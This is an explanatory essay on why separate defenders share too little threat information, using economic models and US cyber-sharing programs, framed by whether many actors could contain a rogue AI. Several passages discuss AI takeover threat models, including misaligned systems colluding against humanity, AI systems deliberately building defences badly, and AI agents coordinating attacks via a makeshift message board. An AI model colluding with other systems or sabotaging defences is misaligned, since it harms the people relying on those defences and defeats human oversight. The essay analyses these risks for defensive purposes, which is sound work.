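# Many defenders against one adversary: the costs of coordinating and sharing information

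## The question: do numbers or unity count for more?

Organisations that face the same attacker can protect one another by sharing what they know. A bank that has worked out how a thief got in can tell other banks, and a health ministry that spots a new disease can tell neighbouring countries. But the organisation that shares bears the burden while others get most of the benefit, so much useful information goes unshared. An attacker under a single command may not have this problem. The contrast has become important in the debate over AI safety, where people disagree about whether the world's many firms, states and AI systems could contain one AI system that had turned against them.

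Suppose engineers at a payments company discover that someone has been inside its network for a week. They have the internet address the intruder worked from and the fingerprint of a file the intruder left behind, and they can see that the intruder got in through a flaw in software that two rivals also run. The company has to decide whether to tell those rivals and the government. The lawyers want to wait, because an early statement may be wrong and may be used in a lawsuit. The sales staff would rather not tell the rivals at all. Nobody is sure which agency to call, or whether the regulator would treat the call as a warning or an admission of fault. The intruder doesn't have to consult lawyers before acting, and may already be trying the same flaw on the rivals.

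Defenders may have very little time for all this. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker who used a team of AI agents to steal login details. An *agent* is an AI model run in a loop with tools to carry out a task over many steps. If the payments company puts off its decision until Monday morning, an attacker could run a six-hour operation ten times in the meantime.

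*Threat information* is anything one defender knows about an attack that would help another, whether a technical trace, a method, a likely target or just a warning. An *indicator* is a technical trace, such as an internet address or a file fingerprint, that others can search for or block. The payments company holds two indicators. Its knowledge of the flaw in the shared software is also threat information, and probably more useful to the rivals, since an intruder can switch to a new address in minutes but can't find a new flaw as easily. *Coordination cost* is the time, money, legal exposure and lost freedom of action that separate parties bear to act together.

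The *warning lag* is the time between the first defender's discovery of an attack and the moment other defenders can act on it. The *reuse interval* is the time an adversary needs to repeat a successful method against the next defender. If the lag is 60 hours and the interval is six hours, the intruder can try the method on ten more firms before any of them can respond, whether the industry has fifty firms or five thousand. An intruder who runs a hundred AI agents in parallel, each at that pace, can make a thousand attempts in the same time.

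### Two arguments about a rogue AI

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) makes the case for numbers. Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, was responding to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a single AI system releases biological weapons in mid-2030 and kills almost everyone. Buterin objects that the scenario lets the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit the world's buildings with air filters and virus sensors. He adds that the defenders don't need to win outright, because a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail might deter an AI that already held a powerful position.

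The argument holds only if local authorities, not puppets of the leading AI, run physical security. The leading AI must also be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody bothers with defence. Buterin concedes that defence is unrealistic if one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else.

Figures on computing power lend some support to the case for numbers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute (the chips that train and run AI models) at the end of 2025. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. So if every system at one such company turned hostile, most of the world's AI hardware would still be elsewhere. But that hardware wouldn't automatically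 be used for defense. Some of it picks advertisements and ranks posts on social media, and its owners would have to learn of the danger and agree to act. The shares are also changing. In Epoch AI's illustration, two leading firms that begin with a fifth of the world's compute and grow theirs a third faster than the world as a whole have about 80 percent within five years.

The opposing argument begins with how easily software can be copied. Developers use far more computing power to train a leading model than to run it once, so the machines that trained it can then run it in very large numbers. Each of these runs is a *copy*, or instance, with its own context and memory. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects powerful AI within a few years. He estimates that it will probably run as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10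 to 100 times human speed, either on unrelated tasks or together. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million such people appeared somewhere in the world.

Other estimates of the population fall in a similar range. Epoch AI put the figure for OpenAI at about 7 million "digital workers" in 2025. It compared the text that the company's models processed in a day with the amount a human worker reads, thinks and writes, and counted only tasks that AI could do at the time. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (October 2026) estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million leading-model agents at once worldwide. A company with the share of compute that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could run, very roughly, 3 to 26 million of them, and everyone else could run the rest.

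The argument holds even if none of these copies is cleverer than a capable human. Several million skilled programmers, engineers and traders who all wanted the same thing and followed one plan would be a formidable opponent for any firm and for most states. Their opponents would be companies that compete for customers and governments that spy on each other, and each would have to decide, like the payments company, whether to call the others.

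Much depends on whether the other AI systems side with the defenders or the adversary. Amodei doubts that having many AI systems would keep them all in check. Developers use broadly similar training methods, which may fail everywhere at once. Nearly all systems may also descend from a handful of base models. And some technologies may favour the attacker so strongly that a few hostile copies could do great harm despite many well-behaved ones.

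In the discussion under Kokotajlo's *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), Abram Demski points out that AI systems would be building the defences Buterin counts on, and that if the best of them had formed a coalition, they could build those defences badly or not at all. Lukas Finnveden thinks that several misaligned systems (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) would probably join forces, overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Another participant isn't so sure, because one of the systems might do better by helping humans defeat the others in exchange for, say, 80 percent of all future resources than by accepting a three-way split. If Finnveden is right, some of the many defenders Buterin counts on would side against humanity.

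The participants also disagree about how large a lead would be decisive. Kokotajlo fears that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson replies that six months seems tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to roll out. If the lead is large enough, no amount of coordination would save the weaker side. Coordination matters when the defenders together have the means to stop an attack but may fail to combine them.

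### What "unity" can mean

An adversary can be unified in three separate ways. *Unity of purpose* means that all parts of a side want the same outcome. Volunteers at a forest fire have this, but they may lack *unity of command*, which requires one authority that can direct every part and that every part obeys. A criminal gang can have unity of command without unity of purpose if everyone takes orders from the boss but half of them plan to run off with the takings. A *shared picture* means that every part has the same up-to-date information. A fleet with both a common purpose and an undisputed admiral can still lack this if its ships are out of radio contact and the admiral is working from yesterday's positions.

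*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction, which shows that a common goal does not guarantee cooperation. It uses "miscoordination" for failures to cooperate among agents that share a goal, and "conflict" for failures among agents whose goals differ. Private information can lead to either. The paper also covers collusion, which is unwelcome cooperation, as between firms in a market. Finnveden's alliance of misaligned systems would be an instance of collusion.

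Copies of one AI model start out identical, which may unite them around a common purpose, though different instructions could give them different goals. Being identical at the start doesn't give them a commander or a shared picture of the situation. One copy learns what another has found only if a message gets through. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after coordinating through an improvised message board, as Kovacs reported in *OpenAI Agents Coordinated via Makeshift Message Board Ahead of Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A July 2026 report from Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers might be limited by how well they can split a problem, coordinate and put the pieces back together.

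Defenders can also have more or less of each kind of unity. The payments company and its rivals presumably agree that they want this intruder gone, but nobody commands them as a group, and their picture of the intruder is poor. A common database of indicators would improve that picture, but every firm would still be free to ignore the database.

### From noticing to joint action

For separate defenders to act as one, somebody has to notice the attack and be both willing and able to tell the others. Those who hear then have to act together in time. A defence can fail at any of these four steps, and fixing one may not help with the next.

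The payments company took a week to notice its intruder and might easily have taken longer. A rival that saw a single odd login might never connect it with anything. A firm must also be willing to share what it has seen, which is what the lawyers and the sales staff are arguing about. A law that shields firms from lawsuits over what they share could change their minds, but it wouldn't help a firm that had seen nothing. A willing firm may still be unable to share. A contract may forbid disclosure, or the engineers may not know whom to call at the other firm. A warning may also rest on intelligence from an allied state, which under the rule of *originator control* decides who else may see or use it. Once the rivals hear of the flaw, each can close it on its own. Throwing an intruder out of a supplier they all use takes much more coordination, because unless they act at the same hour, the intruder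 can move from one network to another and back.

Greater numbers help most with detecting intruders. Suppose that each of fifty firms has a 5 percent chance of spotting a given intruder, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 92 percent. Now suppose that only one in ten of the firms that spot the intruder would get a usable warning to the rest in time. Each firm then has a 0.5 percent chance of providing such a warning, and the chance that at least one firm does is 1 − 0.995<sup>50</sup>, or about 22 percent. The group would need more than 500 firms to get back to 92 percent through numbers alone.

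These figures are invented, and assuming independence overstates the defenders' advantage. Fifty firms that run the same monitoring software may all miss the same intruder, much as Amodei fears that AI systems with similar training may fail together.

If an adversary's copies have real unity of purpose, they are all willing to cooperate. But a copy that finds an exploitable flaw must still recognise what it has found, tell the others and fit in with what they are doing. The adversary's advantage over the defenders therefore depends on how much of the defenders' delay comes from reluctance rather than from difficulties that both sides face.

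### Why cases without AI are evidence

Most of the experience relevant to these points comes from disease outbreaks, allied armies, intelligence services and banks sharing information about hackers, and does not involve AI. It still applies because the defenders against a rogue AI would largely be the same kinds of organization, with the same rivals, lawyers and secrets. Hammond and colleagues similarly write that the risk factors they list, including private information and the difficulty of making credible promises, are not specific to AI. They add that AI systems differ enough from people and companies that the failures and remedies may look different.

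Older cases are better evidence about the defenders than about the adversary, because no general has commanded a million copies of one officer and human attackers have rarely been able to repeat their actions as fast as software can. Cases involving AI agents can fill some of that gap, but they are recent and still few.

The same questions apply to every case that follows: at which of the four steps the defenders stalled, how the warning lag compared with the reuse interval, and whether the adversary had a common purpose, a single command and a shared picture, or only some of these. The balance of resources also matters, because a unified side that won with far more men or machines is weak evidence for the value of unity, and a divided side that lost for lack of equipment is not much better evidence.

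## Why separate defenders share too little: the economic models

The payments company's lawyers and sales staff aren't being foolish. Economists have modelled decisions like theirs for more than twenty years. In these models, firms usually share less than would be best for the group, even when sharing costs little.

### Channels and hubs

Two firms need a channel before they can share information, meaning a known contact, an agreement on what the recipient may do with the information, and some trust. If every pair among n firms keeps its own channel, the group needs n(n − 1)/2 channels, because each firm has n − 1 partners and each channel serves two firms. Ten firms need 45 channels, fifty need 1,225 and five hundred need nearly 125,000. If they all report to a hub instead, they need only n links. In the United States, the hub for a sector is often an *information sharing and analysis center*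 (ISAC), a member organization through which firms exchange threat information.

A hub adds delay, since each report waits while someone checks it, removes the victim's name and decides who should have it. Members also have to put a lot of trust in the hub's staff, its computers and everyone who receives its reports. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, describe two cases in which that trust failed. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services broke with CERT, a government-sponsored center for reporting internet security problems, saying that CERT had passed the company's reports of software flaws to third parties, some of them potential competitors. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT documents about a serious flaw in a Sun Microsystems product and posted the details to a public mailing list. Direct channels can leak too,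 but a hub is a much better target because it holds information about every member's weaknesses.

### Ten firms and one warning

Suppose an intruder attacks ten firms one after another, and each could lose $10 million. A firm without warning has a 50 percent chance of suffering the loss, and a warning cuts that chance to 10 percent. The first victim can warn the others, but this would cost it $0.5 million in staff time, legal advice and lost business.

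The warning is worth 0.4 × $10 million, or $4 million, to each of the other nine firms, for a total of $36 million. The first victim gets none of this because the intruder has already attacked it and left. The victim is therefore $500,000 better off keeping quiet, and it would still be better off keeping quiet if sharing cost only $100.

Suppose the ten firms had met a year earlier, when none of them knew who would be first, and had signed a binding rule that the first victim must warn the rest. Each firm would have had a nine in ten chance of getting a warning worth $4 million and a one in ten chance of paying $0.5 million. Its expected gain compared with having no rule would have been 0.9 × $4 million − 0.1 × $0.5 million, or $3.55 million.

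Getting the firms to sign may still be hard. A firm that stays outside but receives the warnings anyway has an expected gain of $3.6 million, which is $50,000 more than a member's. The members could make staying out worse than joining by refusing to warn outsiders, but that would leave a firm exposed, perhaps one whose systems connect to their own. Alternatively, the other nine firms could compensate the first victim for warning them by paying about $56,000 each, though each would prefer that the other eight pay.

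### Free riding and competition

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, found that firms would hold back information even if sharing it had no direct cost. In their model, two firms each choose how much to spend on security and what fraction of the resulting knowledge to share. A firm's chance of a breach falls with its own spending and with the knowledge it receives, and each firm tries to minimise its spending plus its expected loss. A breach at one firm does not affect the other.

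In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of knowledge from the other firm replaces a dollar of one's own spending. Suppose two firms, A and B, would each spend $900,000 if they were alone. If some outside body makes each of them share half of what it knows, each can cut its spending to $600,000 and be exactly as safe as before, because it gets $300,000 worth of knowledge from the other. If A then stops sharing, B has to go back to spending $900,000, which is $300,000 more. A still receives half of what B knows, so it needs to spend only $450,000 and saves $150,000.

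So a firm that shares less makes its partner spend more, and then benefits from part of the extra spending. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms are free to choose, the only equilibrium is no sharing at all. That is slightly too strong, because sharing is free in the model. Once firm A stops sharing, firm B neither gains nor loses by sharing, so it could continue. Real firms all bear some cost of sharing, though, and even a small one would make B stop too.

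Compulsory sharing lowers both firms' total costs in the model, though it doesn't always make them safer. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a firm that receives its partner's knowledge cuts its own spending so much that its chance of a breach rises from 0.185 to 0.194 percent. The firm still saves more than the extra risk costs it. The model does not count harm to outsiders, such as a hospital's patients or a bank's customers, who might not think the savings justify the added risk.

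As a remedy, Gordon and colleagues suggest that the sharing body charge each member for the losses that the others suffer. Each member would also receive a fixed sum, equal to the losses the others would expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount. A firm that withheld information would then pay for the losses this caused other members, and if every firm shared fully and spent the right amount, the charges and payments would cancel out on average. But the body would have to verify every loss and know how each firm's spending affects its risk. Firms that hide breaches from one another would probably hide them from the sharing body too.

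In a 2002 survey, about 48 percent of respondents said their company told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10 percent said it told an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC). *Rethinking FS-ISAC* (2013), a study of the financial sector's ISAC, argued that the membership rules of many sharing bodies could still lead to free riding or no sharing, and proposed adding an insurance option. The survey results fit the economic models but don't prove them, since firms have other reasons to keep quiet. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* lists perceived legal risks, such as breaking privacy or antitrust law, alongside the fear of helping competitors. Changes to liability law could remove the legal concern, but firms might still fear helping competitors.

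Gal-Or and Ghose found that competition can encourage firms to share. In their model, two firms sell similar products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then they set prices. A firm that shares risks having news of its breaches leak and drive customers away. But its rival benefits, because customers have more confidence in a company that learns from others' experience. The rival raises its prices as demand for its product grows, which lets the sharing firm raise its own. Sharing therefore reduces price competition, and firms gain most from it when their products are close substitutes. Larger firms also share more in this model. A firm that commits before the other decides shares more than it would if both chose at once, because it knows that the other will follow.

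Even so, the firms share less than would maximise their joint profits, and even that amount would be less than is best once customers' interests count. The result also depends on sharing pleasing customers, and if it puts them off, neither firm shares anything. If the shared knowledge lowers a rival's cost on every sale, the rival can cut its prices, which also weakens the incentive to share. The model seems to fit companies that sell security products, which Gal-Or and Ghose use as an example, better than it fits the payments company, whose customers may never learn which other firms it shares information with.

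### The lowest wall and the highest

How much free riding matters depends on how individual efforts combine. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates three cases with a city wall. The city's safety depends on the *sum* of efforts if the wall's strength comes from all the builders' combined labour, on the *weakest link* if the enemy can climb over at the lowest point, and on the *best shot* if there are several walls and only the highest matters.

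In the sum and best-shot cases, the firm that gets the most benefit for each dollar of effort does all the work. Adding identical firms doesn't change the total effort, but the ideal amount grows because more firms benefit, so the shortfall grows with each new firm. If firms differ, a bigger group can help because it is more likely to include one that can do the work very cheaply.

In the weakest-link case, nobody gains by building higher than the lowest neighbour. When everyone builds to the same height, nobody gains by building lower either, provided that height is no more than the least motivated builder would pay for. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985), a correction to the 1983 paper that set out these cases, takes the greatest such height as the outcome. Varian shows that voluntary effort is exactly right for any number of identical firms. When firms differ, a bigger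 group is more likely to include one with very high costs, and everyone's safety falls to that firm's level.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) reports that subjects behaved much as the theory predicts in all three cases when they took turns, but got only part of the way to the best outcome when they had to choose at the same time. Firms deciding whether to invest in monitoring usually face the harder, simultaneous choice, since they can't see what the others are doing.

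Noticing an intruder is close to a best-shot problem, because one alert firm can be enough. Each firm also has the most reason to leave this kind of work to others. If fifty firms cut back on monitoring until each has a 1 percent chance of spotting the intruder instead of 5 percent, the chance that at least one of them does falls from 92 percent to about 40 percent.

Throwing an intruder out of a shared supplier is a weakest-link problem, because the whole effort fails if one firm fails to act. This gives firms little temptation to slack, but even well-meaning firms make mistakes. If each firm independently has a 95 percent chance of acting at the agreed hour, the chance that they all do is about 60 percent with ten firms and only about 8 percent with fifty.

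### Sending the attacker next door

An attacker who can choose among targets creates another problem, which game theorists study with *security games*. In these games, a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker observes this and then strikes where it expects to gain the most. Los Angeles airport has used such models to schedule dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshal Service has used them to assign marshals to flights. In those models, a single defender is responsible for every target.

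In the basic model of *Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015), each of n defenders has its own target, worth v. Guarding the target all the time costs c, and a defender may guard it part of the time for part of the cost. The attacker strikes once, at the least protected target, and picks at random if several are tied.

Suppose ten defenders each guard their targets half the time, and each has a one in ten chance of being struck. Any of them can avoid attack by guarding 51 percent of the time, because the attacker will then go elsewhere. The others have the same incentive, so somebody goes to 52 percent, and the race ends only when everyone has full protection (provided that the value of a target, v, is at least as large as the cost of full protection, c). If each target is worth $10 million and full protection costs $2 million, the ten defenders spend $20 million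 in total. A central planner would have bought no protection and accepted the $10 million loss from a single strike. The ratio between the two totals, which game theorists call the *price of anarchy*, is 2 in this example. With n defenders it is nc/v, so it grows in proportion to the number of defenders.

In a more general version of the model, defenders also bear some loss when the attack hits someone else, and the ratio levels off as the group grows. This is partly because the same background loss enters both totals, and the amount of wasted money still rises with every new defender. A more serious weakness is the model's assumption that the attacker can strike only once. An attacker with ten AI agents might strike all ten targets at the same time. Better security at one firm would then no longer divert the attack to another, and paying $2 million to avoid a $10 million loss would be sensible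 for every firm.

Where attackers do have to choose between targets, diversion gives a firm another reason not to share information. If the payments company tells its rivals how to close the flaw, the intruder has fewer other targets and may come back.

Separate defenders can also protect their targets too little. In *Multi-Defender security games on networks*, Smith, Vorobeychik and Letchford asked what happens if several agencies each use a model built for a single defender. Such a model usually assumes that an attacker with equally good options will choose the one the defender prefers. This assumption is harmless enough with one defender, but it can fail with two. In an example from Lou and colleagues, each defender may leave its target unguarded because it expects the attacker to choose the other target, even though they can't both be right.

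Attacks may also spread from one target to another, so that each firm's protection helps its neighbours. Lou and colleagues simulated networks of 64 linked targets and varied the number of defenders. When attacks spread easily, the defenders bought too little protection, and the shortfall was worst with a moderate number of defenders, each holding several targets. With a separate defender for every target, the result was often close to ideal. A defender with several targets has less reason to protect each one than a defender with a single target, because the attacker may move to another target the same defender owns. On sections of real power grids, most ways of dividing the targets worked nearly as well as central planning, and very fine divisions led to too much protection. Splitting a defence among many owners therefore doesn't always weaken it, and merging half the owners could make things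 worse.

The defenders may not settle into any stable pattern. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (Song, Ling and Fang, 2023) found that this can happen even in quite restricted games when defenders choose among whole patrol schedules instead of single targets. *Mechanism Design for Defense Coordination in Security Games* (Gan, Elkind and colleagues) starts from the waste that independent defenders cause and designs rules to coordinate them.

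### When the warning comes too late

So far the warning has arrived the moment the first victim sends it. In practice the intruder keeps working during the warning lag. If the intruder attacks one firm at a time, then

firms attacked before the warning arrives = min(n, 1 + ⌊warning lag / reuse interval⌋).

The 1 is the first victim. The brackets mean rounding down, so that only complete intervals count, and the total can't exceed the n firms that exist. Here are the results for the ten firms above, with a reuse interval of two days.

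| Warning lag | Firms attacked before the warning | Firms warned in time | Value of the warning to them | Expected gain per firm from a binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 9 | $36m | $3.55m |
| 5 days | 3 | 7 | $28m | $2.75m |
| 9 days | 5 | 5 | $20m | $1.95m |
| 21 days | 10 | 0 | $0 | −$0.05m |

With a 21-day lag, the rule does more harm than good, because the first victim pays for a warning that helps nobody. A firm that expects its warnings to arrive late therefore has a good reason not to join, apart from any wish to free ride. If the reuse interval is only six hours, even a one-day lag exposes five of the ten firms.

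Having many firms in an industry does help when an intruder attacks them one by one. If warnings lag by 21 days and the intruder attacks every two days, only eleven firms in an industry of a thousand are exposed, and the other 989 are warned in time. That protection disappears if the intruder runs a hundred agents in parallel. The formula also underestimates exposure because it starts counting only when the first victim discovers the attack. An intruder attacking every two days could have hit three rivals in the week before the payments company noticed the intrusion.

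### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that firms decide only once whether to share, but real firms face the choice repeatedly. Suppose the other nine would stop warning any firm they caught keeping quiet. By keeping quiet, the first victim would save $0.5 million now but lose $3.55 million, on average, at the next attack of the same kind. It should share if it thinks the chance of such an attack is more than about 14 percent. The threat works only if the others eventually find out who was hit first.

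Gal-Or and Ghose assume that whatever firms share is true, so they don't account for false reports. The models also assume that a firm can use what it receives, but a small company with no security staff may get a warning early and still be unable to act on it.

These models represent the attacker as either a fixed level of danger or a single decision-maker. Many real attackers are separate groups that compete and keep secrets from each other, and *A Strategic Analysis of Information Sharing Among Cyber Hackers* applies the same kind of reasoning to them. If one group has to wait for another to share a working method, the reuse interval gets longer, and even a slow warning may reach defenders in time.

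## Cyber threat sharing in the United States: sector centers and the 2015 law

The United States has tried two of the remedies that the economic models point to. Its ISACs give each industry a hub for sharing information, and the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (*CISA 2015*) reduces the legal risk of telling others about an attack. The law shares its initials with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a federal agency created in 2018 that runs much of the government's side of the system.

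### From the first victim to the other firms

Suppose the payments company's lawyers drop their objections, and the engineers send the intruder's internet address and file fingerprint to the financial sector's ISAC. After its usual checks, the ISAC passes them to other members without naming the company. Most sectors have at least one such center, and many of the centers charge for membership, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2023), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

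If the engineers sent an ordinary email, someone at every other firm would have to read it and copy the address into that firm's security software. Files in a standard format called STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) have fixed fields for what to look for, when the indicator became valid and which malicious program it belongs to, so software can read them without a person's help. A companion standard, TAXII, defines how one computer requests such files from another.

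The file also carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may pass it on. Red limits it to the people who received it. Amber lets them tell colleagues and clients who need to know, green lets them tell their wider professional community, and clear sets no limit. The labels rely on trust, since nothing physically stops a recipient from forwarding a red file. They can also slow sharing. A bank with an amber warning about a supplier's software may have to ask permission before it tells the supplier.

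The ISAC can then pass the indicator to *Automated Indicator Sharing* (AIS), a free government service that began in 2016. *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, describes how AIS handles it. Software scans the file for personal data and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer, because CISA 2015 requires the removal of personal information that isn't directly related to the threat. If the intruder got in with a malicious email to a named clerk, the file can keep the sender's address but not the clerk's name. AIS also hides the identity of the firm that supplied the indicator, and the cybersecurity agency adds a score to help recipients judge how much to rely on it.

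The indicator then goes into one or more of three collections: one for federal agencies, a public one that every participant can read, and the smallest, for organizations that have signed a separate collaboration agreement. A rival's computer retrieves the file and, if all goes well, blocks the address before anyone there reads the file.

Organizations often have trouble using shared threat indicators. Officials at the cybersecurity agency told DHS OIG that many security products still don't properly support the latest versions of STIX and TAXII. Some network sensors have little storage, so their owners can't load every indicator and have to guess which ones matter to them. Some organizations avoid unsorted data altogether and wait for a list made for their own sector.

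So the machines cause little of the warning lag. Most of it comes earlier, while the lawyers argue, or later, while the recipient works out what to do. The flaw in the shared software is the most useful thing the payments company knows, but also the hardest to handle automatically. A firewall can block an address by itself, but a person usually has to decide whether to switch off a payment system to install a patch.

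### What the law protects

Before 2015, a cautious lawyer had several good reasons to advise a company against sharing information about cyber threats. Customers might sue over the data it shared. Competitors who regularly exchanged information might appear to be colluding. If the company sent a report to a government agency, a journalist might obtain it through a freedom-of-information request, and a regulator might treat it as an admission of wrongdoing.

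CISA 2015 deals with each of these. It bars lawsuits over sharing that follows the law's procedures, and it exempts competitors from antitrust law when they exchange threat information for security purposes. Agencies can't release what firms give them under freedom-of-information laws. Regulators can't use it against a firm's lawful activities, but they can draw on it when writing new security rules. The protections also cover methods of exploiting software flaws, which IC OIG's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025) notes are part of the legal definition of a "cyber threat indicator." The payments company could therefore tell its rivals about the flaw as well as the address.

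The law protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information, but customers can still sue it for letting the intruder in. Health department officials told GAO that hospitals and other operators get extra liability protection if they report to the Department of Homeland Security, which gives them a reason to bypass the health department, the agency responsible for their sector.

Lower legal costs can't solve the free-rider problem alone, because a victim that gains nothing from warning others will keep quiet even if sharing is almost free. CISA 2015 helps most when legal concerns are the last obstacle for a firm that already has a reason to share, such as an ISAC membership it values or an expectation that others will share in return.

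### What the auditors found

For its 2023 review, GAO interviewed officials from 14 federal agencies and representatives of seven other bodies, including two ISACs and four industry councils. Together, the agencies used 11 methods to share threat information. All 14 gave briefings and sent written alerts, and nine worked with ISACs. Only the cybersecurity agency used all 11 methods. It and the FBI served every sector, while the other 12 agencies each dealt with their own, so a company may have to choose which agency to call.

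GAO asked open-ended questions about what helped and what got in the way, and then counted the answers. At least a third of the 21 organizations mentioned each of these six barriers:

| Barrier | Federal agencies (of 14) | Other bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Too little money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Limits on sharing classified or sensitive information | 9 | 4 |
| Information arrives late | 7 | 3 |
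| Firms don't volunteer information | 9 | 0 |
| Information is too vague to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak relationships | 6 | 2 |

These are counts of mentions, so they don't show which barrier does the most damage. In the fourth row, nine agencies complained that firms hold back information, but none of the non-federal bodies did. Perhaps industry's representatives don't like to criticise their own members. GAO also chose some of these bodies because they had sharing agreements with the government, so they may know more about firms that share than about firms that don't.

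Only that row is clearly about willingness to share, which a liability law can change. Most of the other rows concern whether a willing organization can share, or whether the recipient can use what it receives. One non-federal body told GAO that many operators in its sector have 10 to 15 employees and few or no security specialists. By June 2022, 68 of the more than 3,000 eligible electricity, oil and gas operators had joined an Energy Department program that detects intrusions. Trust seems to help a lot, since 20 of the 21 organizations said that strong relationships made sharing easier.

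The FBI did not send out a notice about the October 2021 attacks on election officials until March 2022. An intruder who attacked a new target every two days could have reached about 75 more in those five months. Two health agencies said the FBI and the cybersecurity agency might take weeks to tell them about an incident in their own sector.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion, that CISA 2015 had "positively contributed" to sharing. Its evidence is that agencies had written the required procedures, protected personal data and built sharing tools. This shows that agencies carried out the law, but not what firms would have done without it. GAO also writes that organizations outside the federal government had no readily available way to share threat information before the act. That goes too far, because ISACs already existed and GAO had examined such centers in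 2004.

CISA 2015 also requires the inspectors general of seven federal bodies to report jointly every two years. The intelligence community's inspector general (IC OIG), which compiled the results for 2023 and 2024, found that sharing had improved and that agencies generally shared information promptly with the right recipients. The exception was the Commerce Department, which shared only when it had to. The evidence on promptness is thin, at least for the Department of Homeland Security, whose inspector general checked 17 unclassified indicators from each year and found no problems. Even if those 34 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with up to about 8 percent of all indicators being shared late or inadequately.

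This may be consistent with the complaints that GAO heard. An auditor who samples indicators in the system can check how they moved through it, but won't find a warning that an agency never sent or that a victim held back for a month.

### Ten million indicators

The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General published yearly figures for Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS). The figures combine indicators with "defensive measures", which are instructions or tools for detecting or stopping an attack.

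| Year | Indicators and defensive measures (millions) | Federal participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.73 | 33 | 155 |
| 2018 | 4.41 | 33 | 219 |
| 2019 | 4.58 | 45 | 223 |
| 2020 | 12.04 | 52 | 252 |
| 2021 | 9.89 | 21 | 129 |
| 2022 | 0.81 | 18 | 117 |
| 2023 | 1.05 | 17 | 71 |
| 2024 | 10.28 | 18 | 87 |

Two participants account for most of the collapse in AIS volume in 2022 and its recovery in 2024. A federal participant that had supplied about 9 million items stopped sharing in 2022. In March 2024 a private cybersecurity platform joined, and it supplied 89 percent of that year's public collection and 83 percent of the federal one.

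Each of those shares comes to about 4.4 million items, which suggests that the platform put the same material into both collections and that the yearly total counts it twice. Without the platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The platform passes on data from its own customers, so it may represent many observers, but their contributions all depend on one company's decision to stay.

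The number of participants fell by 65 percent between 2020 and 2024. The inspector general blames inadequate outreach by the cybersecurity agency. Some of the firms that left may still receive the same indicators through an ISAC or a security vendor, but the table doesn't show how many.

Volume would be a poor measure even if nothing were counted twice. AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. At that rate each item cost about $11 in 2023 and a little over $1 in 2024, but the drop does not mean that the service became ten times more efficient at stopping intruders. A million addresses that attackers abandoned last week are less useful than one description of a flaw they are still using. Too many indicators can also do harm by filling up a firm's sensors or burying the important ones.

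AI may further shorten the useful life of some indicators. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes an attacker who used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and find ways to evade them. Even a small change to a file gives it a new fingerprint, so an attacker who can produce and test new versions with little effort can make the fingerprints of earlier versions useless.

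More informative measures would be how many recipients used an indicator, how quickly they used it and how many intrusions it stopped that other defences would have missed, but these are hard to determine. In 2023, GAO recommended that the National Cyber Director, who advises the president, set outcome measures for the government's sharing initiatives, and GAO still lists the recommendation as open. DHS OIG asked 135 AIS participants for their views, but only ten replied, all private organizations. They found the service useful, but participants who ignore AIS probably wouldn't answer a survey about it.

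### Warnings that firms aren't allowed to see

The government sometimes knows of an attack before the victim does, because an intelligence agency has been watching the attacker. The government classifies much of this knowledge to protect the source. If an address appears on a block list the day after an intruder first mentioned it in a private message, the intruder will realise that someone is reading those messages.

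Federal agencies therefore keep two automated channels. AIS carries unclassified indicators, and a separate tool for the intelligence community carries top-secret ones, which the payments company can't see. Its best chance of learning what they contain is through the Treasury, the lead agency for the financial sector. IC OIG reports that Treasury staff rewrite intelligence in unclassified form, wait for the department's intelligence office to verify it and then send it to financial firms. Each step adds to the warning lag, and under originator control another agency may have to agree first. Unclassified sharing was incomplete too, since the Treasury was one of two bodies that didn't use AIS to receive indicators in 2023 and 2024.

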